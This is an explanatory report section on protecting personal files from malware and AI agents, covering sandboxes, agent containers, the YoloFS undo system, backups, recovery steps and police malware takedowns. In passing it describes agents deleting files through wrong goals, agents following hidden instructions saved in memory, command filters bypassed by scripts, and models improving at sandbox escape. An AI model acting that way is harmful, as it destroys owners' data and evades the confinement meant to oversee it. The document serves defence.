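When an agent uses a model over the internet, the company that runs the model receives much of the context that a file monitor lacks, including the user's request, the material the agent has read and the commands it is about to run. Deleting three tax documents is suspicious if the user asked for a summary of them but normal if the user asked to get rid of them. A monitor with access to both the request and the command can tell these cases apart. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code makes this kind of judgement.

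A provider can also compare activity across many customers. If agents in fifty accounts run the same folder-wiping command after an update, the provider has good evidence of a fault. An owner who sees only their own agent wipe a folder can't tell whether it was a one-off accident.

However, the provider sees the text of a command but not necessarily its effect on the disk. The $HOME in the GPT-5.6 accidents, for example, could refer to a temporary folder on one machine and all the owner's documents on another. Providers also see nothing when someone runs an open model on their own hardware. More thorough monitoring requires a company, or its software, to examine more of people's requests and files, which some owners will reasonably dislike.

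### Erasing a device through its own service

Apple, Google and Microsoft let people remotely erase or reset certain devices, mainly to protect the data on a lost or stolen one. Anyone who takes over the owner's account may be able to erase a device the owner still has.

In August 2012, hackers got into the Apple account of Mat Honan, a journalist at *Wired*, and used Apple's own service to erase his iPhone, iPad and MacBook. The laptop held photos covering his baby daughter's whole life, and he had no backup.

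In November 2025, the South Korean security company Genians reported a more recent case, in which attackers linked to North Korea stole people's Google passwords and used Find Hub, Google's service for finding lost devices, to reset the victims' Android phones. Google said that the attackers had not exploited any flaw in Android or Find Hub. They had stolen the passwords using malware on the victims' PCs, where a scanner might have detected it, but the phones received a valid command from a service they were designed to accept commands from.

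Detectors that look for foreign code do badly in such cases because the device being erased has none on it. Behavioural detectors on the device don't help much either, because the operating system carries out the reset, which deletes the detector as well as the photos.

The warning signs appear in the account, and might include a login from an unfamiliar device or orders to erase several devices within a few minutes. The account provider is best placed to notice them, and it could delay the erasure or ask for confirmation on another device. But if a phone really has been stolen, a delay gives the thief more time with it, so providers have a reason to carry out the order quickly.

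### Windows, macOS, Android and iOS

Detectors can see much more on a computer than on a phone:

| System | Main built-in protection against malware | What a separate security app can watch |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | Microsoft Defender | Nearly all file activity, through a driver, and it can stop a program |
| macOS | XProtect | Most file activity, if Apple has approved the developer and the owner grants access |
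| Android | Google Play Protect | Installed apps and shared files, but not other apps' private files |
| iOS | Apple's review of apps, and the sandbox | Its own files and whatever the owner shares with it |

Most of the evidence comes from Windows, which criminals attacked most when researchers built the 2016 detectors. CryptoDrop and ShieldFS both rely on a driver that receives each request before it reaches the disk. A Mac security program can do something similar through an interface that Apple provides, but the Windows results may not apply to Macs because the two systems record different details.

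On Android, a security app could detect that photos had disappeared from the shared collection, but it normally couldn't pause the app that was deleting them. On an iPhone, a security app can't scan other apps. AV-TEST regularly tests antivirus products for Windows, macOS and Android but not for iPhones, where there would be little to compare.

Phones need such detectors less because the sandbox already keeps each app away from most of the owner's files. Android and iOS also normally ask the user to confirm before an app deletes a photo it didn't create. But software that can control the screen, as PROMPTSPY could on Android, might tap the confirmation button itself.

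## Tests of confinement and undo

Confinement limits what a program can damage, even if nobody has recognised the program as harmful. Suppose a laptop holds 5,000 photos and an agent can change only the 50 in one holiday folder. The agent can destroy at most 50 photos, whether it is following an attacker's orders, misreading a folder's address or pursuing the wrong goal. Confinement does not protect the files an agent works on, because the agent needs access to them.

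### What operating systems block

The main systems offer several kinds of confinement, and the owner can relax all of them:

| Protection | What it blocks | What the owner can waive |
|---|---|---|
| iOS app sandbox | An app opening other apps' files | Access to selected photos, the whole photo library or chosen files |
| Android app sandbox | An app opening other apps' private files | Access to photos and, for some apps, all shared files or control of the screen |
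| Controlled folder access on Windows | Untrusted programs changing files in folders such as Documents and Pictures | The block on one program, or the whole feature |
| macOS privacy permissions | Apps opening folders such as Documents and Desktop without consent | One folder at a time, or nearly the whole disk |
| Separate user account | A program opening the owner's private files | Any folder the owner shares with that account |
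| Virtual machine | A program reaching the real disk | Any folder the owner shares with the machine |

Controlled folder access, which Microsoft designed to protect against ransomware, is off by default. It allows or blocks whole programs rather than individual changes, so an agent that the owner has allowed can delete everything in the Pictures folder. It also doesn't stop programs from reading files. On a Mac, a program that has the owner's consent to open a folder can both read and change the files in it.

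A virtual machine is usually the strongest barrier in the table. To escape, a program would have to exploit a flaw in the software that runs the simulated computer. The team that tested the Toronto worm relied on this kind of barrier.

But none of these barriers protects files in places where the program is allowed to write. If the owner shares the Pictures folder with a virtual machine, an agent in that machine can delete every photo in the folder. Sharing the folder as read-only prevents this, but then the agent can sort only copies. The owner could also give the agent a copy of the whole folder and compare the two afterwards, which takes extra disk space and a lot of time.

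### Protections made for agents

Microsoft has built further protections for agents into Windows. According to its *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), Copilot Actions, an experimental feature that operates Windows apps on the owner's behalf, runs under its own account. Anyone checking the system's records can therefore tell the agent's changes from the owner's. The owner can also watch the agent and take over.

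The setting that creates these accounts was off by default in the preview. Only an administrator could turn it on, and it then applied to everyone who used the PC. When an agent asks for personal files, the owner can always allow access, be asked every time, or never allow it. According to Microsoft's December 2025 description, this choice covers all six personal folders together, so someone who lets an agent tidy Downloads also gives it access to Pictures. The agent can also open any folder that every user of the PC can open.

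A newer system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), lets an agent's developer list the files and network addresses that the agent needs, and Windows blocks access to everything else. In Microsoft's example, an agent updating a website may change the site's files and read the server's settings, but Windows blocks it from changing those settings, even if the agent decides that would be quicker. The agent can't edit the list, because in Microsoft's words an agent "cannot be its own security authority".

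Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes several strengths of container:

- Process isolation restricts a program's files and network connections while it runs in the user's own session. It is fast enough for programming, and GitHub's command-line agent uses it.
- Session isolation gives the agent a separate account, with no access to the user's screen, clipboard or keyboard.
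- Small virtual machines were still planned in June. Microsoft wanted them for riskier work, partly because research shows language models getting better at escaping from sandboxes.
- For companies, an agent can run on a disposable PC in Microsoft's cloud, away from the user's own machine.

Origin, which examined how the preview was built but not whether its confinement worked, quotes Microsoft's warning about the first versions that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". According to Microsoft's documentation, the Windows preview also could not block a folder inside a permitted one. *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reports that MXC became generally available in October, and these gaps may have closed by then. Tools for companies to manage the containers were not yet available. Home users have no IT department to write a policy, so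 they depend on the limits that the agent's developer chose.

When Zhong and colleagues compared harnesses in spring 2026, the built-in file tools in Google's programming agent, Gemini CLI, needed the user's approval to change anything in the project folder and could not work outside it. Microsoft's Copilot for the code editor VS Code had the same two rules. In both products, the sandbox for other commands was off by default.

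On phones, an agent installed as an app runs in a sandbox, like any other app. Macs are less strict because Apple requires its app sandbox only for programs distributed through the Mac App Store.

### Filtering commands and controlling effects

Most harnesses also check the wording of commands before running them. Zhong and colleagues counted 120 rules for this in OpenAI's Codex, in 4,700 lines of code, and 122 rules in Copilot for VS Code, in 5,600 lines.

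Adding more rules doesn't solve the problem. Software can delete a file in many ways, so a filter that blocks the usual command can miss a short script that does the same thing. The same command text can also have different effects, as $HOME did in the GPT-5.6 accidents.

Permanent approvals are awkward for the same reason. In one of the researchers' tests, Codex needed to replace a word in a single file. The user could permanently approve the editing command, but Codex could then have used it on any file without asking. Approving only the exact command would hardly have saved any effort, because Codex was unlikely to write the same long command again.

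Controls work better at the level of the file system, the part of the operating system that stores and retrieves files. Every program, however it is written, must send the file system a request to open, rename or delete a file, and that request gives the file's actual location. A rule against deleting anything in Pictures therefore applies to every command, as long as no program can reach the disk another way.

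The file system can't distinguish a duplicate from a photo the owner wants, so it can either block all deletions or keep them reversible until someone has reviewed them.

### One deletion in YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system that keeps changes reversible. It sits between the agent and the ordinary disk. The agent sees its own changes as if they had happened, but YoloFS holds them separately until the user accepts them. The researchers call this staging.

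Suppose an owner starts an agent in a folder of family photos and asks it to remove the duplicates. The agent wrongly includes the only copy of the birthday photo:

1. The agent runs a command that deletes 150 photos. YoloFS doesn't ask for permission, because the agent is working in the folder where the owner started it.
2. YoloFS hides the 150 photos from the agent and records each deletion in a journal. All the photos are still on the disk.
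3. When the command finishes, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted.
4. If the agent notices the mistake, it can return to the previous snapshot and try again. Otherwise it carries on.
5. At the end of the session, the owner reviews the remaining changes. They can commit them, discard them or leave them staged for later. Only committing removes the photos from the disk, and the agent can't do that itself.

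The owner can only commit or discard all of the session's changes together. An owner who agrees with 149 of the deletions but wants to keep the birthday photo would therefore have to get the photo restored before committing the rest.

Edits work in a similar way. When the agent first opens a photo for writing, YoloFS makes a copy and applies the edit to the copy. If an AI editor redrew a face, the original would survive until the owner committed the change. The review would list the photo as modified, but the owner would still have to look at the photo to notice the changed face.

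A snapshot is only a marker in the journal, so taking one after every command doesn't slow the system down. YoloFS also keeps the history that the agent abandons when it returns to an earlier snapshot, which lets the owner see what went wrong. Older tools are more limited. Git tracks only selected files and stores its history in a folder that an agent can delete. OverlayFS, a standard Linux tool that can also hold changes separately, failed after about 50 snapshots in the researchers' tests.

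#### Asking before a secret is read

Undo can't reverse a program's reading of a password, so YoloFS asks for permission before an agent reads sensitive files. For each folder, the user can allow all access, allow only reading, allow reading but require permission for each change, require permission for any access, or forbid access. A folder's rule overrides the rule for the folder that contains it.

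By default, YoloFS asks the user before a command running in a project accesses the user's home folder. The request names the file and says whether the program is trying to read or change it. The command waits for an answer, and if none comes in time, YoloFS denies access. The user can save an answer as a lasting rule. The agent can't answer its own requests or change the rules.

This should reduce the harm from a command that looks innocent. If a downloaded component tries to read the owner's login key while the agent is building a program, the owner is asked about the key rather than the build command.

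### Eleven tasks with hidden damage

Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks to test whether agents would use the undo function. In each task, a routine command also did hidden damage. In one, a program that was supposed to check code for errors deleted some of it. The agent could sometimes have found the danger by reading a script first, but three tasks used compiled programs with no source code to read.

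The researchers gave the tasks to Claude Code, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without YoloFS. They didn't tell it to look for damage. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in 8 of the 11 tasks. In one task, the code checker deleted two files. The agent reasoned that this was unusual for such a tool and restored the earlier snapshot.

Without YoloFS, Claude Code allowed the damage in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user before proceeding in the other. Codex asked in all 11 whether it could run the command outside its sandbox, but it didn't mention the hidden damage, so a user might well have agreed.

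In the three tasks that Claude Code with YoloFS didn't correct, it saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied a project's source files to a new folder and deleted the originals, which the agent took for a normal part of releasing software. The other two overwrote settings. In all three cases the original files were still on disk, so a user could have rejected the changes. The researchers didn't test whether users would do so.

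Eleven tasks are too few for a precise success rate. Even if they were a random sample of such accidents, the true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 94%. The projects were also tiny, with 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to notice.

The damage in these tests came from commands that did something the agent hadn't expected. If an agent had decided to delete 15 years of family photos, the list would show it exactly the deletions it intended. A wrong goal was the most common model fault in the 290 incident reports. Self-correction will probably help less when the goal is wrong, which leaves the owner's review as the main protection.

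### Success and interruptions in routine work

A safer file system would be of little use if it stopped agents from doing their jobs. Zhong and colleagues therefore tested 112 simple tasks, such as reading, moving or deleting a file inside or outside the project folder. They counted how often each agent needed an answer from the user to continue:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Interruptions per task |
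|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's interruptions without reducing its success rate. Success rates of 98% and 99% differ by only about one task. Most of Gemini's failures occurred because it refused to work outside the project folder. Codex did as well as YoloFS on both measures because it can write freely inside its sandbox and asks for permission only when it needs to go outside it. But the sandbox doesn't provide a way to undo changes made inside it.

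A program stood in for the user and approved every request, choosing "don't ask again" where it could. The count excludes YoloFS's final review. About 81 of the 112 tasks changed files, and counting one review for each would raise the average from 0.4 to about 1.1 per task, which is higher than the average for Claude Code alone. The comparison would be fairer on longer jobs, where one review could replace dozens of requests.

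The extra layer caused little slowdown. In a test that used the source code of the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, YoloFS was about as fast as the ordinary file system, except that it took an additional 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files.

#### What YoloFS doesn't cover

YoloFS is a research system for two versions of the Linux kernel, so it can't protect a family's photos on a Windows laptop or a Mac. The researchers connected it to Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini.

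It also controls only files, so it can't undo an email or a payment, or stop an agent from forwarding a private document that the owner has let it read.

The tests didn't include an agent or attacker trying to break through the barrier. YoloFS runs inside the Linux kernel and checks every file request the agent's commands make. The design is sound, but a flaw in the kernel or in YoloFS could still let an agent or attacker get around it.

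### Agents that repair damage

In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether an agent could repair a harmful change after it had reached the disk, and do so in a way that people approve of. They assumed that something else had already detected the harm.

They began by asking people what a good repair looks like. A language model wrote 775 scenarios in which an agent had caused harm, along with plans for repairing it. Then 230 people with programming skills compared 1,130 pairs of plans, rating each plan on eight qualities, such as speed, thoroughness and avoidance of new harm.

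People preferred quick, narrowly focused plans. With the other ratings equal, one extra point on a five-point scale raised the odds that someone would choose a plan by about 29% for speed and 28% for focus, but lowered them by about 27% for thoroughness. Those preferences make sense when a data leak has to be stopped immediately. They could be a poor guide after a malware infection, because a quick repair may leave the attacker another way in.

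Two people rated each of 130 pairs, and the raters often disagreed. Their agreement scored only 0.15, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues attribute this to differences in what people value. That is plausible, but hurried or confused ratings would also lower the score.

#### Fifty repairs on a simulated desktop

The researchers then built BackBench, a set of 50 repair tasks on a simulated Linux desktop. In one, the agent has posted confidential employee data in a public chat channel and has to limit the damage. Each task allows either 15 or 50 actions.

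The study compared three versions of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The basic version started work directly. In the other two, Claude first wrote ten plans and a second model selected one. The second model was GPT-4.1 with written guidance on the eight qualities in one version, and a much smaller model trained on the 1,130 human comparisons in the other.

People watched videos of two agents attempting the same repair and chose the better one. From these choices, the researchers estimated that people would prefer the agent with the trained selector to the basic agent 67% of the time, and the agent with written guidance to the basic agent 61% of the time. These are leads of 120 and 75 points on a scale like the one used for chess ratings. The advantage was clearest when the agents had only 15 actions.

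Whether training beats written guidance is less certain. People slightly preferred the trained version, but an automated judge ranked the guided version higher. Either way, having the agent consider several plans and choose among them by human preferences seems to help.

The 67% figure comes from comparisons between agents, so it is not a repair rate. An agent can win a comparison by repairing more, working faster or causing less new damage, even if neither agent restores everything. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some harm is irreversible. If the drive has already erased the birthday photo, a good agent can only report the loss and avoid making it worse.

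A repairing agent can also cause new damage. The agents in BackBench had the computer's administrator password, which gave them more power than a tidying agent should have. Staging the repairs would let the owner check them before they take effect. This would suit a damaged folder better than a continuing leak, because more data would escape during the review.

### How often an agent should ask

The argument for frequent requests is that answering one takes seconds, while the loss of a photo can be permanent. If someone gives an agent 20 tasks a day and takes ten seconds to answer each request, Claude Code's rate of 0.9 interruptions per task adds up to about 18 hours a year. Many people would gladly give up that much time to save their family photos.

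Approval requests don't reliably prevent harm, since people approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. Some users also turn the requests off because they appear too often. Overly strict limits can likewise lead users to turn off safeguards, as with the Cursor user who disabled delete protection.

Microsoft disagrees with Zhong and colleagues about when to set an agent's limits. With MXC, the developer or a company's IT staff set them before the agent starts. This avoids interruptions, and hidden instructions can't gain extra access by prompting a tired user to approve it. Zhong and colleagues think nobody can predict an agent's needs well enough, so they let the user change the rules during the work. This is more flexible, but it brings back some of the approval requests and the risk of careless approval.

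Fixed limits seem better for files that an agent has no reason to change. Making an archive of old family photos read-only causes almost no inconvenience, because its owner rarely edits it. A folder that the owner wants the agent to sort can't be read-only, and for that folder a system like YoloFS has a clear advantage over asking the owner to approve each command.

Its final review could become tiring too. Nobody would check a list of 100,000 changed files line by line, and a user who always commits without looking gains little beyond the agent's own corrections. Showing deletions first, with a thumbnail of each photo, would probably help home users, since a person can recognise a photo of a child's birthday much faster than its file name.

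## Removing the software and restoring the data

Once a program has damaged someone's files, the owner has to stop it, remove it and restore the files. The order of these steps affects how much data can be recovered.

Official bodies write most of their guidance for organisations. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) treats response as one part of managing risk all year round, which is little help to someone whose photos are disappearing. Britain's NCSC gives a more concrete order in *Malware*: disconnect the infected machines, reset passwords, wipe the machines and reinstall the operating system, check that the backup is clean, restore from it, and watch for signs of remaining infection. For one person's devices, the order might look like this:

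| Step | Laptop | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Disconnect | Turn off Wi-Fi, unplug network cables and backup drives | Turn on airplane mode and check that Wi-Fi is off |
| 2. Stop the program | End the program itself, or cut the power if files keep disappearing | Force the app to close; on Android, restart in safe mode, which disables downloaded apps |
| 3. Keep evidence | Photograph any messages and copy the agent's log to a USB stick | Photograph the screen with another device |
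| 4. Revoke access | On another device, change passwords, sign out everywhere and cancel access keys | The same, and withdraw the app's permissions |
| 5. Remove | Wipe and reinstall after malware; uninstall or restrict a mistaken agent | Delete the app, or reset the phone if that fails |
| 6. Restore | Copy files back from a clean backup | Restore photos and contacts, and get apps from the official store |
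| 7. Verify | Check the files, run a scan and watch for new changes | Check the photos, permissions and account logins |

Disconnecting a device from the network stops malware from sending files out and a cloud service from copying the deletions to the owner's other devices. It doesn't stop a deletion script that is already running, and closing an agent's chat window doesn't always stop one either. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, advises organisations to switch a machine off only if they can't disconnect it, because switching it off loses the evidence in its memory. That advice suits a company investigating a break-in, but a family usually cares more about its photos than about evidence.

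The owner should change passwords on another device because malware on the laptop could record the new ones. A new password doesn't always end open sessions, so a thief with stolen logins, such as those VOLTA collects, may stay signed in until the owner signs out every device. The NCSC warns organisations to check that a reset won't lock them out of systems they need for recovery. A home user could similarly lose access to the email account that receives the reset codes.

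The fifth step depends on whether malware or a mistaken agent caused the damage. Wiping the laptop is the safest response to malware because the owner can rarely be sure they have found all of it. After an agent's mistake, wiping is usually unnecessary, and reinstalling the system may overwrite deleted files that the owner could still have recovered. If malware deleted the files, the owner can copy the whole drive before wiping it, or put in a new drive and keep the old one.

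An agent that followed hidden instructions may have saved them in its memory or settings, as happened in the ClawWorm experiment. Restoring the old memory or settings after reinstalling the agent would bring those instructions back. A virus scan of the backup probably wouldn't find them, because they are ordinary sentences. It is safer to start with a blank memory and fresh settings.

Some Android apps, like PROMPTSPY, cover the Uninstall button with an invisible layer. Safe mode should help against them because downloaded apps can't run in it. If someone is erasing devices through the owner's Apple or Google account, the owner should secure the account before reconnecting the phone to the internet, because a command to erase it may be waiting.

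The last step is to check the recovered data. NCCoE's *Data Integrity*, a NIST project that covers honest mistakes as well as malware, sets the goal that this data should be "accurate, complete, and free of malware". Each requirement needs its own check. A scan can find known malware, a file count can show whether anything is missing, and hashes stored before the damage can show whether the contents are right. Without stored hashes, the owner has to open files and check them, starting with any that the agent edited.

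### Recovering deleted and encrypted files

The first place to look for deleted files is the Recycle Bin or Trash, although files deleted by a typed command usually skip it. Phones normally keep deleted photos in a similar folder for a few weeks.

If the bin is empty, the owner should stop using the laptop. A deleted photo on a magnetic hard disk stays there until something overwrites it, and nearly everything a computer does writes to the disk, including searching the web for recovery software and installing it. If the disk has 100 gigabytes of free space, some of it holding deleted photos, a 20-gigabyte system update spread evenly over that space would overwrite about a fifth of it. The share of damaged photos could be higher, because a photo that has lost only part of its data may not open. The safest course is to shut the laptop down, connect the disk to another computer, copy the entire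 disk, and run the recovery software on the copy.

Solid-state drives leave much less to recover because of TRIM commands. Shutting down quickly still makes sense, but the drive may already have erased the files, or may continue erasing them when someone switches it back on. Phones also encrypt their storage, so recovery programs rarely get anything useful from deleted blocks. Many memory cards and USB sticks never receive TRIM commands, so the camera card that once held a deleted photo may be a better place to look for it than the laptop.

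Encrypted files are still on the disk, but the owner needs the key to read them. NCSC's *Mitigating malware and ransomware attacks* points victims to the No More Ransom Project, which collects free decryption tools, though for most ransomware there is no known way to decrypt the files without the key. Someone without a backup should keep the encrypted files in case a tool appears later. NCSC warns that paying the ransom doesn't guarantee the return of the data and leaves the computer infected.

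### Backups that the program can't reach

A backup avoids most of these difficulties, provided the harmful program can't change it. Many people rely instead on synchronised storage such as iCloud or OneDrive, which keeps a folder the same on several devices. This protects a photo if the laptop is lost or damaged, but if an agent deletes the photo, the service deletes it from the phone as well. The NCSC points out that cloud services often synchronise immediately after ransomware has replaced files with encrypted copies. It recommends a service that keeps earlier versions and protects them from immediate deletion.

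How long the service keeps those versions matters as much as whether it keeps them, because an owner will probably notice an empty Pictures folder within a day or two but may not notice a redrawn face in a photo for months. The table compares some common arrangements.

| Where the copy is | Deletion noticed the same day | Altered photo noticed after six months | Malware that has the owner's passwords |
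|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronised folder without old versions | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Synchronised folder with 30 days of versions | Recoverable | Lost | Lost if the malware can delete the versions |
| Drive that is always plugged in | Recoverable if the program left the drive alone | Recoverable only if the drive keeps old versions | Probably lost |
| Two drives used in turn, one always unplugged | Recoverable | Recoverable only if a drive keeps old versions | Recoverable |

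The last row includes a second drive because a program can reach a backup drive whenever the owner plugs it in. *Protect your business from ransomware* warns that ransomware can also reach storage elsewhere on the network, and even cloud backups if the service manages old versions badly. The NCSC says some attackers have destroyed backups before starting the main attack. It therefore advises against leaving backup drives connected all the time, and against relying on two copies on one removable drive or several in one cloud service.

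Agents raise the same problem even when no one intends harm. An agent with access to the owner's cloud account may be able to delete old versions along with the current files, so the backup should have a login that the agent doesn't have.

NCSC tells organisations to test regularly that they can restore their files. A family can do this by restoring one folder to a new location a couple of times a year and opening a few pictures. After an incident, restoring to a new location is also better than overwriting the existing files, because it keeps any documents the owner has written since the last backup. NCSC adds that the backup should be connected only to a device known to be clean, and that ransomware may have been copied into the backup long before anyone noticed it.

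### Remote models, local models and built-in filters

If harmful software depends on a model that a company runs, the company can cut off the software's access by cancelling its key or closing the account. This can stop the software on thousands of devices at once, including those whose owners don't know about it. Cutting off access doesn't remove the program or restore files, and the program's ordinary code may keep working, as VOLTA's password-stealing code would.

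An owner can get the same protection sooner by disconnecting the laptop. Disconnecting it doesn't stop an agent that runs on a company's servers and has access to the owner's mailbox or online photos. That agent can keep deleting while the laptop is off, so the owner has to revoke its access in the settings of the mailbox or photo service.

If the program uses a local model, no company can cut off its access to the model, and disconnecting the device from the internet doesn't stop it. The owner has to stop the program, then remove both the program and the model. Deleting only the model file may disable the program for a while, but the program could download the file again. Some legitimate apps also share models, so before deleting the file, the owner should check which programs use it.

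Reinstalling from a trusted source doesn't remove a filter that is part of the operating system, because the official installer puts it back. Some filters can be turned off, though perhaps only by parents or by adults who prove their age. Otherwise the owner may have to replace the operating system. Someone with an ordinary PC can usually install Linux. Owners of some Android phones can install another version of Android, such as GrapheneOS on Google's Pixel phones, but this erases the phone, and some banking apps may not run afterwards. An iPhone owner can't replace iOS and would need a different phone.

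Replacing the device won't help either if the law requires the same filter on every new one. The files may be easier to save than the device. If a filter only hides a photo, the owner can copy the file to another computer before erasing anything, unless the filter also blocks copying.

### How police removed Emotet

Some owners will never follow these steps because they don't know their computers are infected. Police have sometimes removed malware from their computers remotely, without asking them.

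Emotet gave criminals control of infected Windows computers and let them install other malware, including ransomware. It infected 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021, about 45,000 of them in the United States, according to Nextgov's *Justice Notches Major Win with Global Botnet Takedown* (2021). Emotet cost one North Carolina school district $1.4 million in damage and clean-up. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* describes how authorities in the United States, Germany and several other countries took down the network in January 2021.

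The removal used Emotet's own update system:

1. On about 26 January, police replaced the malware on Emotet's servers with a file they had made. Hasherezade and Segura, who analysed the file for Malwarebytes, quote a US affidavit that attributes this to a "trusted foreign law enforcement partner", which press reports identified as Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA.
2. Infected computers downloaded the file as if it were a normal update.
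3. On 25 April, the file uninstalled Emotet. Early reports had given the date as 25 March, because the code counts months from zero.

WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021) reports that roughly one million computers were still infected at that point. TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* quotes the BKA as saying that "more than 50,000 IT systems" had been redirected to its servers for evidence. These figures measure different things, and neither counts successful removals.

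The uninstaller did little more than stop Emotet from starting again. It deleted the entries that launched the program but failed to move the program's file, and it did not remove other malware. This narrow scope lowered the risk of damaging someone's computer. But Emotet's operators had sold access to other criminals, so a computer could still have ransomware on it after Emotet was disabled. The FBI's removal of Qakbot in 2023 had a similar limit. Courthouse News reports that the FBI had identified more than 700,000 apparently infected computers and, under a search warrant, sent an uninstaller designed to detach them from the criminals' network.

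In BornCity's *Emotet reportedly uninstalls itself on April 25, 2021*, an IT blogger objected that the Emotet operation's changes to people's computers could count as computer sabotage under German law.

### The FBI's deletion of PlugX

PlugX spreads through USB drives and lets its operators steal information from Windows computers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* says that China's government paid a hacking group called Mustang Panda to develop this version, and that many of the infected machines were home computers.

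The French security company Sekoia found that PlugX would delete itself on command. The FBI tested the command and concluded that it did not disturb the computers' normal functions or collect their contents. A federal court in Pennsylvania issued nine warrants, the first in August 2024, and by early January 2025 the FBI had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks. The FBI informed owners afterwards through their internet providers.

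It is hard to tell what share of infections this covered. Schneier's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* quotes the FBI's figure of at least 45,000 US internet addresses that had contacted the PlugX server since September 2023. But one computer can use many addresses over a year, and a whole office can share one. The same problem applies to the wider international campaign, which sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*.

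The command also couldn't reach offline computers or unplugged USB sticks, as SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses* had pointed out in advance. Plugging in one of those sticks later could reinfect a cleaned computer.

Both operations worked because infected computers regularly contacted a server that the authorities could take over. This method would not work against a worm that runs its own model on infected computers and needs no central server.

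### Objections to remote removal

These clean-ups were themselves remote deletions on private computers, made without the owners' consent. The best defence is that they deleted very little and that criminals or spies already had access to the computers. An expert quoted by the security company ImmuniWeb warned that removal could still damage a computer with an unusual configuration, and that hostile states might disguise attacks as clean-up campaigns. The court's approval and the FBI's tests partly address the risk of damage, but not the risk of disguised attacks.

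Germany has now written such powers into law. *Germany reinforces cyber-attack defence* (2026) reports that the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, adopted the bill in November 2026 with the governing parties' votes. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, then approved it, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu* (2026). GI, Germany's society of computer scientists, had noted that an early draft gave these police powers a statutory basis for the first time, which gives some support to the blogger's objection to the Emotet operation.

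The June version of the German federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (Bundesregierung, 2026), would let federal police read, delete or change data connected with an attack. They could do this without the owner's knowledge, on victims' computers as well as attackers'. The explanatory notes mention sending malware its own uninstall command. Police would have to limit their changes to the relevant data and reverse them afterwards, as far as technically possible.

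If the intrusion would let police collect data from a private device without consent, they need a court order, and there must be an urgent danger, for example to the computers of many people. In an emergency they can start without the order, but their authority to continue lapses unless a court confirms it within three days.

Vogtschmidt, Bünger and colleagues (2026), in *Gegen die Einführung von Hackbacks und offensiver Cyberabwehr*, a motion from the opposition party Die Linke, object that the bill doesn't require a judge's approval. The bill does require it for the private devices just described, though not for every intrusion. Their other arguments are stronger. Police who break into computers through security flaws have a reason to keep those flaws secret, which leaves everyone else exposed. Identifying an attacker also takes time, so acting quickly increases the risk of hitting the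 wrong system.

Critics cited in heise's *Permission for Hackback* add that professional attackers work through other people's devices, so the measures would mostly affect third parties. The interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, replied that the law is for averting specific threats and doesn't permit indiscriminate retaliation. A prompt and precise notice of what the police deleted would be the more practical safeguard for the owner of an infected laptop. But the bill allows the police to forbid operators of affected systems from disclosing a measure, and they need a court's consent only to keep that ban in place beyond 12 months.
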